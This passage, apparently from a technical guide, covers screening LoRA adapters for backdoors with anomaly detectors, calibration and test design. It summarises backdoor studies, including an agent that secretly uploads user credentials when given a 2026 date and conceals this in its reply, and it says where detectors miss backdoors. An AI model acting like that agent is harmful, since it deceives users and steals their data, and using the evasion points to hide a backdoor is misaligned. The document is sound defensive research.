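where F is the 95th percentile of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. For 60 adapters, this is 30.0 × 1.84, or about 55. For 30 adapters, it is 59.9 × 2.77, or about 166.

The cut-off rises because a small sample makes the variance in some directions look too small. If the features are unrelated and scaled, the true variance is 1 in every direction, but estimates from 60 adapters typically range from about 0.2 to about 2.3. The detector divides by these estimates, so an ordinary deviation in the direction with the lowest estimate counts about five times too much. With 30 adapters, the lowest estimate is typically below 0.1. Some clean adapters then get large distances by chance, and a backdoored adapter needs an even larger distance to be flagged.

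The next table shows how often a 5% cut-off catches three of the backdoors considered earlier.

| Fitting adapters | Cut-off | One feature 4 standard deviations out | All 20 features up by 1 | Two features with a correlation of 0.95 at +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariances known | 31 | 70% | 78% | 100% |
| 200 | 36 | 61% | 73% | 100% |
| 100 | 43 | 53% | 67% | 100% |
| 60 | 55 | 43% | 58% | 97% |
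| 30 | 166 | 21% | 29% | 57% |

A firm that ignored the estimation error and used 31.4 as the threshold would flag about 44% of new clean adapters if it fitted the detector on 60 adapters, and about 90% if it used only 30.

The calculation fails with 20 or fewer adapters because the covariance matrix has no inverse. Twenty adapters vary in at most 19 directions, so the estimated variance in at least one direction is zero. Some software substitutes a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the missing directions and any backdoor that lies in them. *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension* (2019) warns that the sample covariance is already a poor estimate when the numbers of samples and features are close, and that the pseudo-inverse greatly magnifies errors in the smallest variances.

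Detection with Mahalanobis distance also gets worse on real data when the covariance comes from few examples. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) finds this when using the distance to spot requests that a language system wasn't built to handle.

### The same trouble in other detectors

An Isolation Forest doesn't estimate covariances, but a single reference model can still change its scores a lot. Suppose the clean values of one feature are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16, and a candidate is at 15. A forest fitted to these values gives the candidate a score of 0.63. If the firm removes the reference at 16, the candidate's score falls to 0.56, even though its nearest reference is now 4 away instead of 1. With the reference at 16, there was a wide gap above 11, and a random cut would usually land there. Without it, every cut falls between 8 and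 11, so the candidate is always on the same side as the reference at 11.

Adding more trees doesn't help with this, because it reduces only the variation that comes from the random seed. *Isolation Distributional Kernel* (2020), which describes a related method that also divides the data at random, found that scores varied less across ten seeds with 1,000 random divisions than with 100. Some variants of the forest are also more stable than others. The one in *Robust Isolation Forest using Soft Sparse Random Projection and Valley Emphasis Method* (2025) was significantly more stable over 24 datasets than every other variant tested except one. But even if forests of 10,000 trees fitted to the same 60 adapters produce nearly the same ranking with every seed, fitting them to another 60 adapters might produce a different ranking.

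*Functional Isolation Forest* (2019), which adapts Isolation Forest to curves, includes the more relevant test. It redrew the dataset 100 times at each sample size and tracked the scores of four fixed curves. A normal curve's score at first fell as the sample grew, so small samples had made the curve look more unusual than it was.

In a One-Class SVM, a large share of support vectors can mean that the kernel is too narrow or that there are too few adapters. The smallest sphere around a set of points in 20 dimensions can depend on as many as 21 of them. So even with a reasonable kernel width, support vectors can make up about a third of a pool of 60 fitting adapters, or 70% of a pool of 30.

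Simpler detectors may work better when there are few clean models. *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) compared one-class methods on 100 small datasets unrelated to screening models. A support vector machine had an average AUC of 69.4%, against 79.2% for a nearest-neighbour method and 81.1% for a single Gaussian. The results varied widely between datasets, so they don't show which method would suit the firm's adapters.

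### A leave-one-out check

The firm can measure the problem with clean adapters alone:

1. Remove one fitting adapter, along with any near copies, and fit the detector to the rest.
2. Score the removed adapter and compare the result with its score when it was part of the fit.
3. Rank the 1,000 candidates with the reduced detector, and count how many of the original top 30 are still in the top 30.
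4. Repeat for every fitting adapter. With an Isolation Forest, keep the seed fixed, then separately change the seed without removing anything.

Theory predicts the result of step 2 for Mahalanobis distance with 20 features. If the firm knew the true covariances, the squared distance would average 20 whether or not the fit included the adapter.

| Fitting adapters | Average squared distance when included | When left out |
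|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19.9 | 22 |
| 60 | 19.7 | 32 |
| 30 | 19.3 | 83 |

A left-out average more than four times the included one means that the detector has mostly memorised its references.

There is no standard for how much the top 30 may change. If ten of the 30 drop out when the firm removes one adapter, it would have been investigating those ten because of a single reference. A stable list is weaker evidence about the detector's reliability, since each refit uses 59 of the original 60 adapters. A stricter test splits the pool randomly in half, fits a detector to each half, and compares their rankings. This overstates the instability somewhat, because each half has only 30 adapters.

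The check can't show that a detector works. A detector that gives every adapter the same score would pass it perfectly.

### Tests with smaller samples

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of clean models available to BARBIE. They had 200 for each of four datasets and set the limits from 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them (20 to 180 models). As the number rose, the false positive rate fell sharply and the true positive rate fell slowly.

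The small pool caught slightly more backdoored models because its limits were too narrow, which also made it flag many more clean ones. On any one indicator, before BARBIE widens its limits, a new clean model has a 9.5% chance of falling outside the range of 20 reference models but only a 1.1% chance with 180. Zhang and colleagues kept the widening setting fixed throughout. If they had raised it for the small pools until the false positive rates matched, those pools would probably have lost their advantage in detection.

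Fu and colleagues tested Deep SVDD, the neural method that OCGEC uses, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They treated one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, and repeated this for each class. The average AUC was 64.8% with about 5,000 normal photographs and 61.1% with 100. Cutting the data fiftyfold therefore lowered the AUC by less than four percentage points, but the method was weak even with the larger set. The samples were images described by their raw pixels, not models described by chosen features, so the firm can't use this result to estimate how many clean adapters Deep SVDD would need.

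### Comparing with a single clean model

Some recent methods use only one clean model as a reference. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoored agent that runs commands for its user. When the agent is given a date in 2026, it adds a command that uploads the user's credentials and doesn't mention the command in its reply. One way they detect the backdoor is to train a clean model with the same recipe as the suspect, then check whether the suspect has moved further from the base model than the clean model has.

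The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how much fine-tuning shifted the weights in each matrix. It is the largest difference, at any value, between the share of base weights below that value and the share of fine-tuned weights below it. Each model's score is its highest statistic across the measured matrices. A separate comparison covers the models' internal activity on 500 prompts that don't contain the trigger.

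| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model's weight movement | 0.0030 | 0.0280 |
| Backdoored model's weight movement | 0.0067 | 0.0410 |
| Ratio | 2.20 | 1.46 |
| Ratio after equal numbers of training steps | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| Ratio for internal activity | 1.04 | 1.20 |

The proposed rule flags a suspect model if the weight ratio exceeds 1.3 or the activity ratio exceeds 1.15. On the larger model, the weight ratio falls below its threshold once the two models being compared have had the same amount of training, leaving only the activity ratio to flag the suspect. On the smaller model, the activity ratio is below its threshold.

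The main weakness is having only one clean model of each size. A second clean model has an even chance of moving further than the first. Requiring a ratio of 1.3 lowers the chance of a false alarm by an unknown amount, because nobody has measured how much clean models vary between seeds. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their thresholds "a point estimate rather than a calibrated noise floor". In Lelle's adapters for a larger Qwen model, the seed affected the size of the weight changes more than the backdoor did, so the concern is realistic.

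The backdoored models are also not all independent. The tests include three of each size, but two of them were made by training the first one further, so their similar results are unsurprising. Pallakonda and colleagues also chose the thresholds after seeing the models that the thresholds separate.

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compares hidden states, the internal numbers that a language model computes for a prompt. The contamination here is harmful medical advice mixed into the fine-tuning data, with no trigger. The method has four steps:

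1. Run the base model and the candidate on 10 to 30 prompts, and subtract their hidden states at a middle layer.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break hidden states into separate features, to split each difference into parts.
3. Remove the parts that mostly reflect writing style.
4. Add up the squares of what remains, and average the results over the prompts.

The reported AUC is 100% on a small Qwen model, even when only 1% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. However, this AUC appears to compare prompts rather than models, measuring the chance that a prompt scores higher on the contaminated model than on a clean reference. If two clean models averaged 10 and 12 on the same 30 prompts, and the scores within each model varied by only about 0.3, the AUC between them would be almost 100% even though neither is contaminated.

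The best evidence against this explanation is a control experiment in which Parekh also fine-tuned the model on harmless legal-persona data and on random tokens. The AUC was about 50% in both cases, so not every change in the data produces a high score. But the study doesn't give the number of clean models, which the firm would need to judge how often a new clean model would exceed the threshold.

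Parekh sets the threshold two standard deviations above the clean average and states that the false positive rate is below 2.5% "by construction". That is true if the scores follow a bell curve with a known average and standard deviation. If both were estimated from five clean models, the expected rate would be about 7%, and from three, about 11%. If the standard deviation measures variation between prompts rather than between models, it doesn't determine a false positive rate for models.

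Other figures are also puzzling. The gap between contaminated and clean scores was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%, so twenty times as much harmful data hardly changed it. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the contamination. With the published constants, the formula predicts an AUC of about 62% at 1% contamination, but the reported AUC was 100%.

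Detection was also weaker in two other settings. The AUC was about 82% on SmolLM2, where clean scores varied much more, and 82% to 86% when the fine-tuning used a rank-4 LoRA adapter. The LoRA result matters most to the firm because all its candidates are LoRA adapters.

### Remedies and their costs

Training more clean models is the most direct remedy, and it often takes less compute than expected. The four fine-tuning runs behind Pallakonda and colleagues' comparison, two clean and two backdoored, took at most about 8 hours in total on one A100 graphics card. With 19 clean models of one size, a new clean model would have only a 5% chance of moving further than all of them, and training those 19 might take about 40 hours. A different experiment in the same study took up to 270 hours for 161 runs. If the firm fitted its detector on 200 adapters instead of 60, detection of the single-feature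 backdoor would rise from 43% to 61%. Extra adapters trained with one recipe won't help if real adapters vary in ways that the recipe doesn't.

One option is to use fewer features. With 5 features and 60 adapters, the Mahalanobis cut-off is 13.0, close to the 11.1 for known covariances. A detector limited to those five features would nearly always catch a backdoor that moves one of them 4 standard deviations from its mean, but it would miss nearly all backdoors that affect only the other 15.

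The firm must choose its features before seeing any test results, and it could easily choose badly. Changing the description took OCGEC from chance to an AUC above 90%, and the size of the weight changes was the weakest kind of feature in one study of LoRA adapters and the best in another. *How Much Data is Enough?* (2026), on medical data, notes that only the strongest patterns of variation are stable in small samples. Keeping only those patterns would make the estimates steadier, but a backdoor may lie in a weaker one, as in the earlier PCA example. A safer approach is to keep one feature from each closely related group and record the differences within the group as a single extra feature.

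*Shrink the covariance estimate.* Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a much simpler matrix:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − ρ)Σ̂ + ρvI.

Here Σ̂ is the covariance matrix estimated from the fitting adapters, v is the average variance of the features, and I is the identity matrix, which treats all features as unrelated. A ρ of 0 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a ρ of 1 discards everything except the average variance. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which picks the ρ expected to bring the estimate closest to the true matrix. If ρ is above zero, the resulting matrix always has a usable inverse, even with fewer adapters than features.

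However, shrinkage weakens the correlations that a backdoor might break. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.95, the backdoored adapter at +1 and −1 has a squared distance of 40. If the other 18 features are unrelated, the Ledoit–Wolf formula gives a ρ of about 0.8 with 60 adapters, and the adapter's squared distance falls to about 2.5, which is ordinary. The detector would get better at catching the other two backdoors in the first table, but it would miss this one. Real features are more closely related, so the formula would give a smaller ρ, but even at 0.1 the squared distance is only about 14.

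The shrinkage strength ρ that best estimates a covariance matrix may not be the best for finding backdoors. *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions* (2025) studies shrinkage when there is only one item to test, which requires an assumption about which directions the anomaly is likely to lie in. A firm with only clean adapters cannot check this assumption.

One option is to borrow clean models from a related task. Zhang and colleagues tried this with BARBIE, using substitute models that had the same architecture and were trained on similar images. The table shows averages over 12 attacks.

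| Candidates | References | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Same task | 98.8% | 2.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing pictures | 94.7% | 0.9% |
| Handwritten digits | House numbers | 90.6% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same task | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clothing pictures | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| ImageNette | Same task | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| ImageNette | STL-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 6.5% |

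To get these results, Zhang and colleagues widened the limits further and let each candidate have a few abnormal indicators. For handwritten digits, they raised the widening setting from 1 to 4.5. They chose these values through experiments that a defender without backdoored models couldn't fully repeat. The detector also did worse than its average in some cases, catching only 43% of CIFAR-10 models with one kind of photographic-filter trigger.

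Borrowed references also make the false positive rate harder to predict. *Impact of covariance mismatched training samples on constant false alarm rate detectors* (2020) showed this in signal detection. When the reference samples had a different covariance, a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 10,000 gave about one in 1,000 on average, and the rate varied from case to case by about that same amount. If the firm borrows adapters, it should use them only for fitting and calibrate with adapters that match the candidates.

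## When clean models differ among themselves or from the candidates

Adding clean models makes a detector's estimates steadier, but only if they are the right kind. A mixed population contains several groups of clean models, such as adapters for coding and adapters for translation. A population is mismatched when the candidates come from a process that the references don't represent, as might happen if the firm trains its references for 200 steps while publishers on the hub train theirs for 2,000. Mixing can hide a backdoored model that falls between the groups, a mismatch makes the false positive rate unpredictable, and a population can have both problems.

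### Clean models in several groups

Suppose one feature is around 0 in 30 of the firm's 60 fitting adapters and around 10 in the other 30, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A compromised candidate is at 5, five standard deviations from the centre of either group.

A single Gaussian fitted to all 60 adapters has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.1, because most of the variation is between the groups. The compromised candidate is therefore exactly average, while a clean adapter at 0 is one standard deviation from the average. Limits at three standard deviations run from about −10 to 20, so the candidate passes, as would compromised adapters at −8 and 18.

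A nearest-neighbour score easily detects the candidate. The candidate's closest references are typically at about 2 and 8, each about 3 away, whereas only about one in 20 new clean adapters is more than 0.3 from its nearest reference.

An Isolation Forest gives a borderline result. A random cut between 2 and 8 leaves the candidate on the same side as one of the groups. The candidate is outside that group's range, so it follows the same path as the group's outermost member. It therefore gets the same score as a clean adapter at the edge of its group, and moving the groups further apart would hardly raise that score. The sloping cuts of Hariri and colleagues make no difference here, because with a single feature there is no slope to vary.

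The result for a One-Class SVM depends on the kernel width. With a width of 1, the candidate has almost no similarity to any reference and falls outside the boundary. With a width of 7, its average similarity to the references is 0.77, compared with 0.68 for a clean adapter at 0, so the candidate looks more normal than the clean adapter. Unfortunately, the rule of thumb based on the median distance between references gives a width of about 7, because just over half of all pairs have one adapter in each group.

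Mixing different kinds of clean models is less of a problem for a two-class detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built one that made no errors, even though its benign adapters came from eight quite different datasets.

### One threshold for several groups

Even a good score can treat groups unequally if they share a threshold. Suppose that a fifth of clean adapters belong to a minority group whose scores spread about twice as widely as the majority's. A threshold that flags 5% of all clean adapters could then produce these false alarms among the firm's 980 clean candidates:

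| Group | Clean candidates | False alarms | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 784 | 10 | 1.25% |
| Minority | 196 | 39 | 20% |
| All | 980 | 49 | 5% |

The held-out rule still meets its guarantee, which covers only the average false-alarm rate across all adapters. But publishers in the minority group get four-fifths of the false alarms. Backdoored adapters in the majority group are also harder to detect, because they are flagged only if they are unusual enough to cross a 1.25% threshold instead of a 5% one.

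*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the standard remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction. The builder divides the models into groups in advance and compares each candidate only with calibration models from its own group. The guarantee on the false positive rate then holds within each group if the group's clean candidates and calibration models are exchangeable.

Calibrating each group separately takes many more calibration models. If 8 of the firm's 40 calibration adapters belong to the minority group, the smallest possible p-value in that group is 1/9, or about 11%, so the firm can't flag any adapter in it at the 5% level. It would need 19 calibration adapters from the minority group, or about 95 in total if it draws them at random.

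Leaving the candidate out of the count, as *CBD* did, also causes a larger error when groups are small. *KMM-CP* (2026) leaves the candidate out within each group. With eight calibration adapters, its 5% threshold is the highest of their scores, so the expected false positive rate is 11%.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) moves each group's threshold towards the pooled one, and does so more for smaller groups. This makes the thresholds steadier, but may leave small groups with much of the unfairness that the method was meant to remove.

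Groups can also overlap. Three base models, three ranks and five tasks make 45 combinations, and the firm has fewer calibration adapters than that. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers overlapping groups, so the firm could aim for the right rate for each base model, each rank and each task separately. That makes 11 groups instead of 45, but it doesn't guarantee the right rate for every combination.

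### Candidates from a different process

Adapters on public hubs vary widely in rank and base model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 image-generation adapters on one large platform. Among those with a readable rank, 47% had rank 16, 18% had rank 4 and 15% had rank 32. About 69% were for one family of base models and 19% for another. A firm whose references all had rank 16 would have no comparable references for more than half of the adapters with a readable rank.

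Many harmless differences can shift a detector's features:

| Difference | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Weight matrices differ in number and size, so Huster and colleagues compared only models with the same layers. |
| Base model | In the adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, feature vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.32 within a base model and −0.15 across base models. |
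| Task | The size of each layer's weight change was enough for Africa and colleagues to tell seven kinds of training picture apart with an average AUC of 85%. |
| Data size | Salama and colleagues found larger weight changes with smaller datasets. |
| Learning rate | The unscaled rule of Khilar wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual rate. |
| Optimiser | There is little sign of an effect so far. Africa and colleagues couldn't identify the optimiser from the direction of the weight changes. |
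| Adapter rank | A higher rank raised the best feature of Lelle even in clean adapters. |
| Training length | In *SilentCall*, the backdoored models stood out less once the number of training steps was equal. |

How much each difference matters depends on the features. Khilar reports that the clean references for that method must share the candidate's base model but don't need to share its task.

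Calibration doesn't reveal a mismatch if the calibration adapters come from the same source as the fitting adapters. In the conformal test of Bates and colleagues, a low p-value is evidence that a candidate comes from a different distribution, which can also be true of a harmless adapter.

Suppose that a feature averages 10 in the firm's clean references, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the firm flags adapters above 13.3, a threshold that 5% of clean adapters like its own exceed. If publishers on the hub train for longer, their clean adapters might average 13 with the same standard deviation. The firm would then flag 44% of them, or about 430 of the 980 clean candidates.

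A mismatch in the other direction hides backdoors. If clean adapters on the hub average 7, a backdoor that raises the feature by 3 brings an adapter to 10, the average of the references. The firm gets very few false alarms and may conclude that the detector is working well.

As with MNTD's accuracy gap, the AUC wouldn't reveal either problem.

### When a harmless difference outweighs a backdoor

Among Lelle's adapters for the smaller Qwen model, backdoors raised the best feature by about 4% on average, while doubling the rank, a harmless change, moved it about five times as far. The backdoors were therefore detectable only by comparison with adapters of the same rank. Within each rank, the feature separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly, though the tests at ranks 8 and 32 had only three of each.

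On the larger Qwen model, the random seed had a similar effect. The average shift from a backdoor was 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, but only 0.26 times on the larger one. Adapters trained from the same seed stayed close together whether or not they had a backdoor:

| Seed | Range of the feature, clean and backdoored together (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73 to 6.00 |
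| 2 | 6.14 to 6.38 |
| 42 | 6.23 to 6.42 |

The clean adapter from seed 42 therefore had a higher value than every backdoored adapter from seed 1. In effect, the adapters are grouped by seed, but publishers rarely record the seed, so a defender can't tell which group a stranger's adapter belongs to. Lelle concludes that more clean adapters wouldn't restore the separation, because they would only give a better estimate of how much clean adapters vary, and that variation is already larger than the effect of the backdoor.

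The source of the training data can matter even when the subject is the same. Africa and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise adapters fine-tuned on pictures of birds. The AUC was 95.7% when the bird adapters for training and testing came from the same two picture collections. When they trained the classifier on bird adapters from one collection and tested it on those from the other, the AUC fell to 77% or 85%, depending on which collection they used for training.

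### Novelty and harm in image adapters

Africa and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, also tested whether novelty alone can identify harmful adapters. They wanted to find, without producing any images, adapters made for generating child sexual abuse material. They trained no adapters on such material and instead used harmless substitutes, the closest of which was the apparent age of people in synthetic face pictures.

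Their main test set had 957 adapters for one image generator, each trained on a single subject. Of these, 300 were for faces grouped by apparent age, 300 for kinds of plants and animals, and the rest for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. They varied the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random. For each adapter, they took the output direction of its strongest change to each of 16 weight matrices and joined these directions into a vector of 12,480 numbers.

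For the novelty test, Africa and colleagues left one category at a time out of the reference set and measured how unusual its adapters looked compared with the remaining references. They used two scores, the distance to the most similar reference and the error left after describing an adapter by the references' main patterns of variation. The results were 0.96 for textures, 0.92 for scenes and 0.49 for age. These are presumably AUCs, since they describe 0.49 as chance, but they don't say which score produced them.

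The detector therefore flagged harmless adapters with distinctive subjects and missed the age category, which it was meant to find. The features contained enough information to identify that category, since a simple classifier trained with labels separated it from the other six with an AUC of 99.8%. The other categories may differ from one another at least as much as the age adapters differ from them. If so, this is the same problem of mixed populations, but in thousands of dimensions.

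The experiment shows that an adapter's novelty can be a poor guide to whether it has the property an inspector cares about. It doesn't measure how well novelty detection finds backdoors, because it left out whole subjects rather than compromised versions of a familiar subject.

A detector trained with labels was much better at ignoring irrelevant adapters. Africa and colleagues trained it to tell three age groups apart, then applied it to 627 adapters for unrelated subjects. It never assigned one to an age group with more than 70% confidence, and the highest of its three probabilities averaged 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. They warn that a detector that works on harmless substitutes may not work on the real target. Real adapters may also combine several subjects, unlike those in the test.

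A classifier given the same directions could identify the rank, learning rate and optimiser no better than chance, with AUCs of 51%, 55% and 43%. The features therefore vary little with these settings but strongly with the subject. A firm that used them to look for backdoors would need references covering the same subjects as its candidates.

Africa and colleagues also trained 60 adapters that learned age only behind a trigger word and 60 that learned it openly. A classifier separated the two sets perfectly. But the adapters with triggers were apparently also trained on extra harmless pictures to preserve their ordinary behaviour, so the classifier may have partly relied on that difference.

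### Remedies and what they cost

*Fitting a separate detector to each group* is the most direct remedy, but it leaves few clean models for each detector. In one round of the IARPA programme, Huster and colleagues had to divide 210 models among nine combinations of task and architecture. That left about 23 models for each classifier, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. With about four times as many models, the average AUC was still only 77%. If the firm divided its 100 adapters equally among three ranks, it would have about 20 for fitting and 13 for calibration at each rank. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/14, or about 7%.

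A less demanding version subtracts each group's own average and pools what remains. In the example with groups at 0 and 10, the compromised adapter would be five standard deviations from its group's average, whichever group it was labeled with. Pooling assumes that the groups vary by similar amounts. If they don't, an attacker can choose the rank or task with the widest limits.

Subtracting the base model or rescaling the changes can help, but subtraction alone isn't enough. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used LoRA adapters, which already contain only the change from the base model, and the base model still dominated their features. Khilar's rescaling to a typical size removed the false alarms caused by a different learning rate, but it also discards the overall size of the change, which was one of Lelle's most useful measurements.

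*Regress out known training variables.* The firm can predict each feature from training records and score only the part that the prediction doesn't explain. Suppose that a feature averages 8 in clean adapters after 100 steps, 10 after 200 and 12 after 400. The prediction is

8 + 2 × log₂(steps/100).

If clean adapters have a standard deviation of 1 around this prediction, a candidate at 12 is ordinary after 400 steps but four standard deviations from the prediction after 100. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) addresses the more general problem of finding cases that are unusual given their known characteristics. Its weighted p-values lack the kind of dependence that makes the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure valid, so the firm couldn't simply apply that procedure to them.

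Regression needs accurate records, but only 21% of the adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues had detailed ones, and a publisher can falsify them. In the example, an attacker who trained for 100 steps could claim 400 and make a suspicious value look normal. The firm can at least confirm the rank from the shapes of the adapter's matrices. It should avoid predicting far beyond the training lengths in its own references.

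Retraining the references with the candidate's recipe removes most of the mismatch when the recipe is available, as *SilentCall* assumes it is. To flag a candidate at the 5% level, the firm needs at least 19 clean references for each recipe. For 30 candidates, each with a different recipe, the firm would need to train 570 adapters and find suitable training data for all of them. The method is better suited to a regulator that sets the recipe than to a firm screening strangers' adapters.

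The firm can decline to score an adapter if too few reference adapters are comparable to it. It should base this decision on the adapter's base model, rank, modified layers and task, not on its anomaly score. The detector is meant to give backdoored adapters high scores, so a rule that excluded every adapter with a very high score would exclude the ones the firm is looking for.

If the firm's references all had rank 16 and the candidates had the same mix of ranks as the survey, abstaining would leave about 526 of the 1,000 candidates unscored. Those adapters need another check, such as trigger inversion or input monitoring. If the firm let them through by default, an attacker could avoid the detector by choosing an unusual rank.

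### Checking for a mismatch

The firm can test for a mismatch with clean adapters from the same source as the candidates:

1. Pick adapters from the hub at random, without looking at their anomaly scores.
2. Vet them by a separate method, such as trigger inversion, until 20 have passed.
3. Score the 20 with the finished detector and count how many exceed the threshold.
4. Count how many score above the median of the calibration set.

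If the hub's clean adapters are exchangeable with the firm's 40 calibration adapters, about one of the hub's 20 should exceed the threshold. The chance that four or more would is only 3.8%, so that result would be good evidence of a mismatch. A smaller count is less informative, because even if the true false positive rate on the hub were 20%, four or more would exceed the threshold only 59% of the time. At the 44% rate in the earlier example, that would happen more than 99% of the time.

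Step 4 checks for the mismatch that hides backdoors. About 10 of the 20 should score above the calibration median. In the example where clean adapters on the hub average 7 instead of 10, only about one would. The firm should make both counts separately for any large group, because a good overall result can hide a bad result in a minority.

If the check fails, the firm can use the 20 vetted adapters as a new calibration set. These adapters come from the same population as the candidates, so flagging candidates that score above all 20 gives an expected false positive rate of 1/21, or 4.8%. Fitting the detector to some vetted adapters would also help, but the firm would need to vet more, since it can't use the same adapter for both fitting and calibration.

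Recalibration corrects the false positive rate but not the score. Suppose the score is an adapter's distance from the reference average, which is 10. Clean hub adapters at 7 then score 3, while a backdoored one at 10 scores 0. Any threshold that flags the backdoored adapter also flags the clean ones, so the firm has to refit the detector with better references.

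## Testing the detector, and what a test cannot show

The firm in the running example now has a detector and a threshold, and it has checked how well its references match the hub. To find out how many backdoored adapters the detector would catch, the firm has to plant some backdoors itself.

### The order of the test

1. *Freeze the detector.* The firm records the features, scaling, scoring rule, random seeds and threshold, and changes none of them from here on.
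2. *Measure false alarms.* It scores clean adapters that played no part in fitting or calibration. Vetted adapters from the hub are best, provided that the firm hasn't already used them to recalibrate.
3. *Plant backdoors.* It trains backdoored adapters for this test only. For each one, it also trains a clean twin with the same settings and data but no poisoned examples.
4. *Check the backdoors.* It confirms that each trigger works and that the adapter otherwise behaves normally. A failure to flag an adapter whose backdoor doesn't work isn't a miss.
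5. *Count detections.* It records how many backdoored adapters and how many twins exceed the threshold, separately for each type of attack and each training recipe.

The twins show whether the detector responds to the backdoor or to the way the firm trained its test adapters. If the detector flags 18 of 20 backdoored adapters but also 15 of their 20 twins, it is responding mostly to the training method.

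Counting detections separately for each type of attack matters because an average can hide a complete failure. Zhang and colleagues tested the older detector ABS on image classifiers with 100 categories. It caught every model in which a small patch triggered the attack on pictures of any class, but none in which the patch worked on only one class. The average detection rate across the two attacks is 50%.

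The planted backdoors should therefore differ in the kind of trigger (a rare word, a phrase, a topic), in what the trigger makes the model do, and in the share of poisoned examples. Some should come from direct edits to the weights instead of poisoned data. The firm should also vary the rank, learning rate and training length.

### Tuning on planted backdoors

Suppose the detector misses half of the planted backdoors. The firm tries another kernel width, drops three features, and tests again on the same adapters. Its detector is now partly two-class, because backdoored models influenced its design even though none were in the fitting data. The same is true if the firm uses planted backdoors to choose how far to widen BARBIE's limits or when to stop training OCGEC.

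Choosing the setting that catches the most test adapters can exaggerate how well the detector works, for two reasons. The first is luck. If the firm tries 20 settings that each catch half of all backdoored adapters, and the results are independent, the best setting will catch about 14 of 20 backdoored test adapters by chance. Results on the same adapters are usually related, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. The second reason is that the chosen setting may suit only the backdoors that the firm planted.

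Tuning on planted backdoors can still improve a detector, but the firm then needs new backdoors for the final test. More adapters with the same kind of trigger would correct for lucky results on the first set but wouldn't show whether the detector works on other attacks, so the firm should hold out whole attack types and recipes. If it can plant six types, it might use two for development and save four for the final test. Once it changes the detector in response to that test, those four types become development data too.

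Xu and colleagues held out several things in this way when they tested the two-class version of MNTD:

| What differed from the models used for training | Detection AUC |
|---|---|
| Trigger shape, handwritten digits | 97% to 99.9% |
| Trigger shape, CIFAR-10 | 89% to 98% |
| Effect of the trigger (every class shifts to the next) | 99% to 100% |
| Way of inserting the backdoor | 93% to 99.99% |
| Source of the defender's pictures | 83% to 99.6% |
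| Network architecture | 81% to 90% |

The detector's results are lowest on new architectures, but the change in architecture may not be the only cause. That test also used a harder task and only 640 shadow models instead of 4,096, and Xu and colleagues report no result on the same task for an architecture the detector had already seen.

### How little a small test proves

If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models, its true false positive rate could still be well above zero. A detector with rate p raises none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test fails to rule out at 95% confidence:

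p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean models tested, no false alarms | Highest rate not ruled out | False alarms that rate would cause among 980 clean candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 217 |
| 20 | 14% | 136 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 71 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 49 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 |

Unnervik and Marcel tested on 12 clean networks, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 22% even if they had set a threshold and seen no false alarms. MIST flagged none of its 40 clean models, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

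A firm that sets its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate should expect some clean adapters to exceed it. If 5 of 100 new clean adapters do, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. If 20 of 400 do, it runs from about 3% to 8%.

Detection rates are just as uncertain. If the detector catches 16 of 20 backdoored adapters, the confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 56% to 94%. If it catches 10 of 10, the true rate could still be as low as 74%.

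These calculations assume that the test models are independent draws from the population the firm cares about, which is rarely true of planted backdoors. A hundred adapters with the same trigger type give a precise detection rate for that type and almost no information about any other. If a detector worked on all of eight attack types, and those eight were a random sample of the types in use, it could still fail on up to 31% of types. Attackers don't choose at random, so even that figure may be too optimistic.

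### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no firm would use. Consider two detectors:

- Detector A scores 80% of compromised adapters above every clean one. It scores the other 20% no differently from clean adapters.
- Detector B scores every compromised adapter above 90% of clean adapters but below the remaining 10%.

Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 90%. At a false positive rate of 5%, A catches 81% of compromised adapters and B catches none. If 10 of the firm's 1,000 candidates were compromised, A would find about eight.

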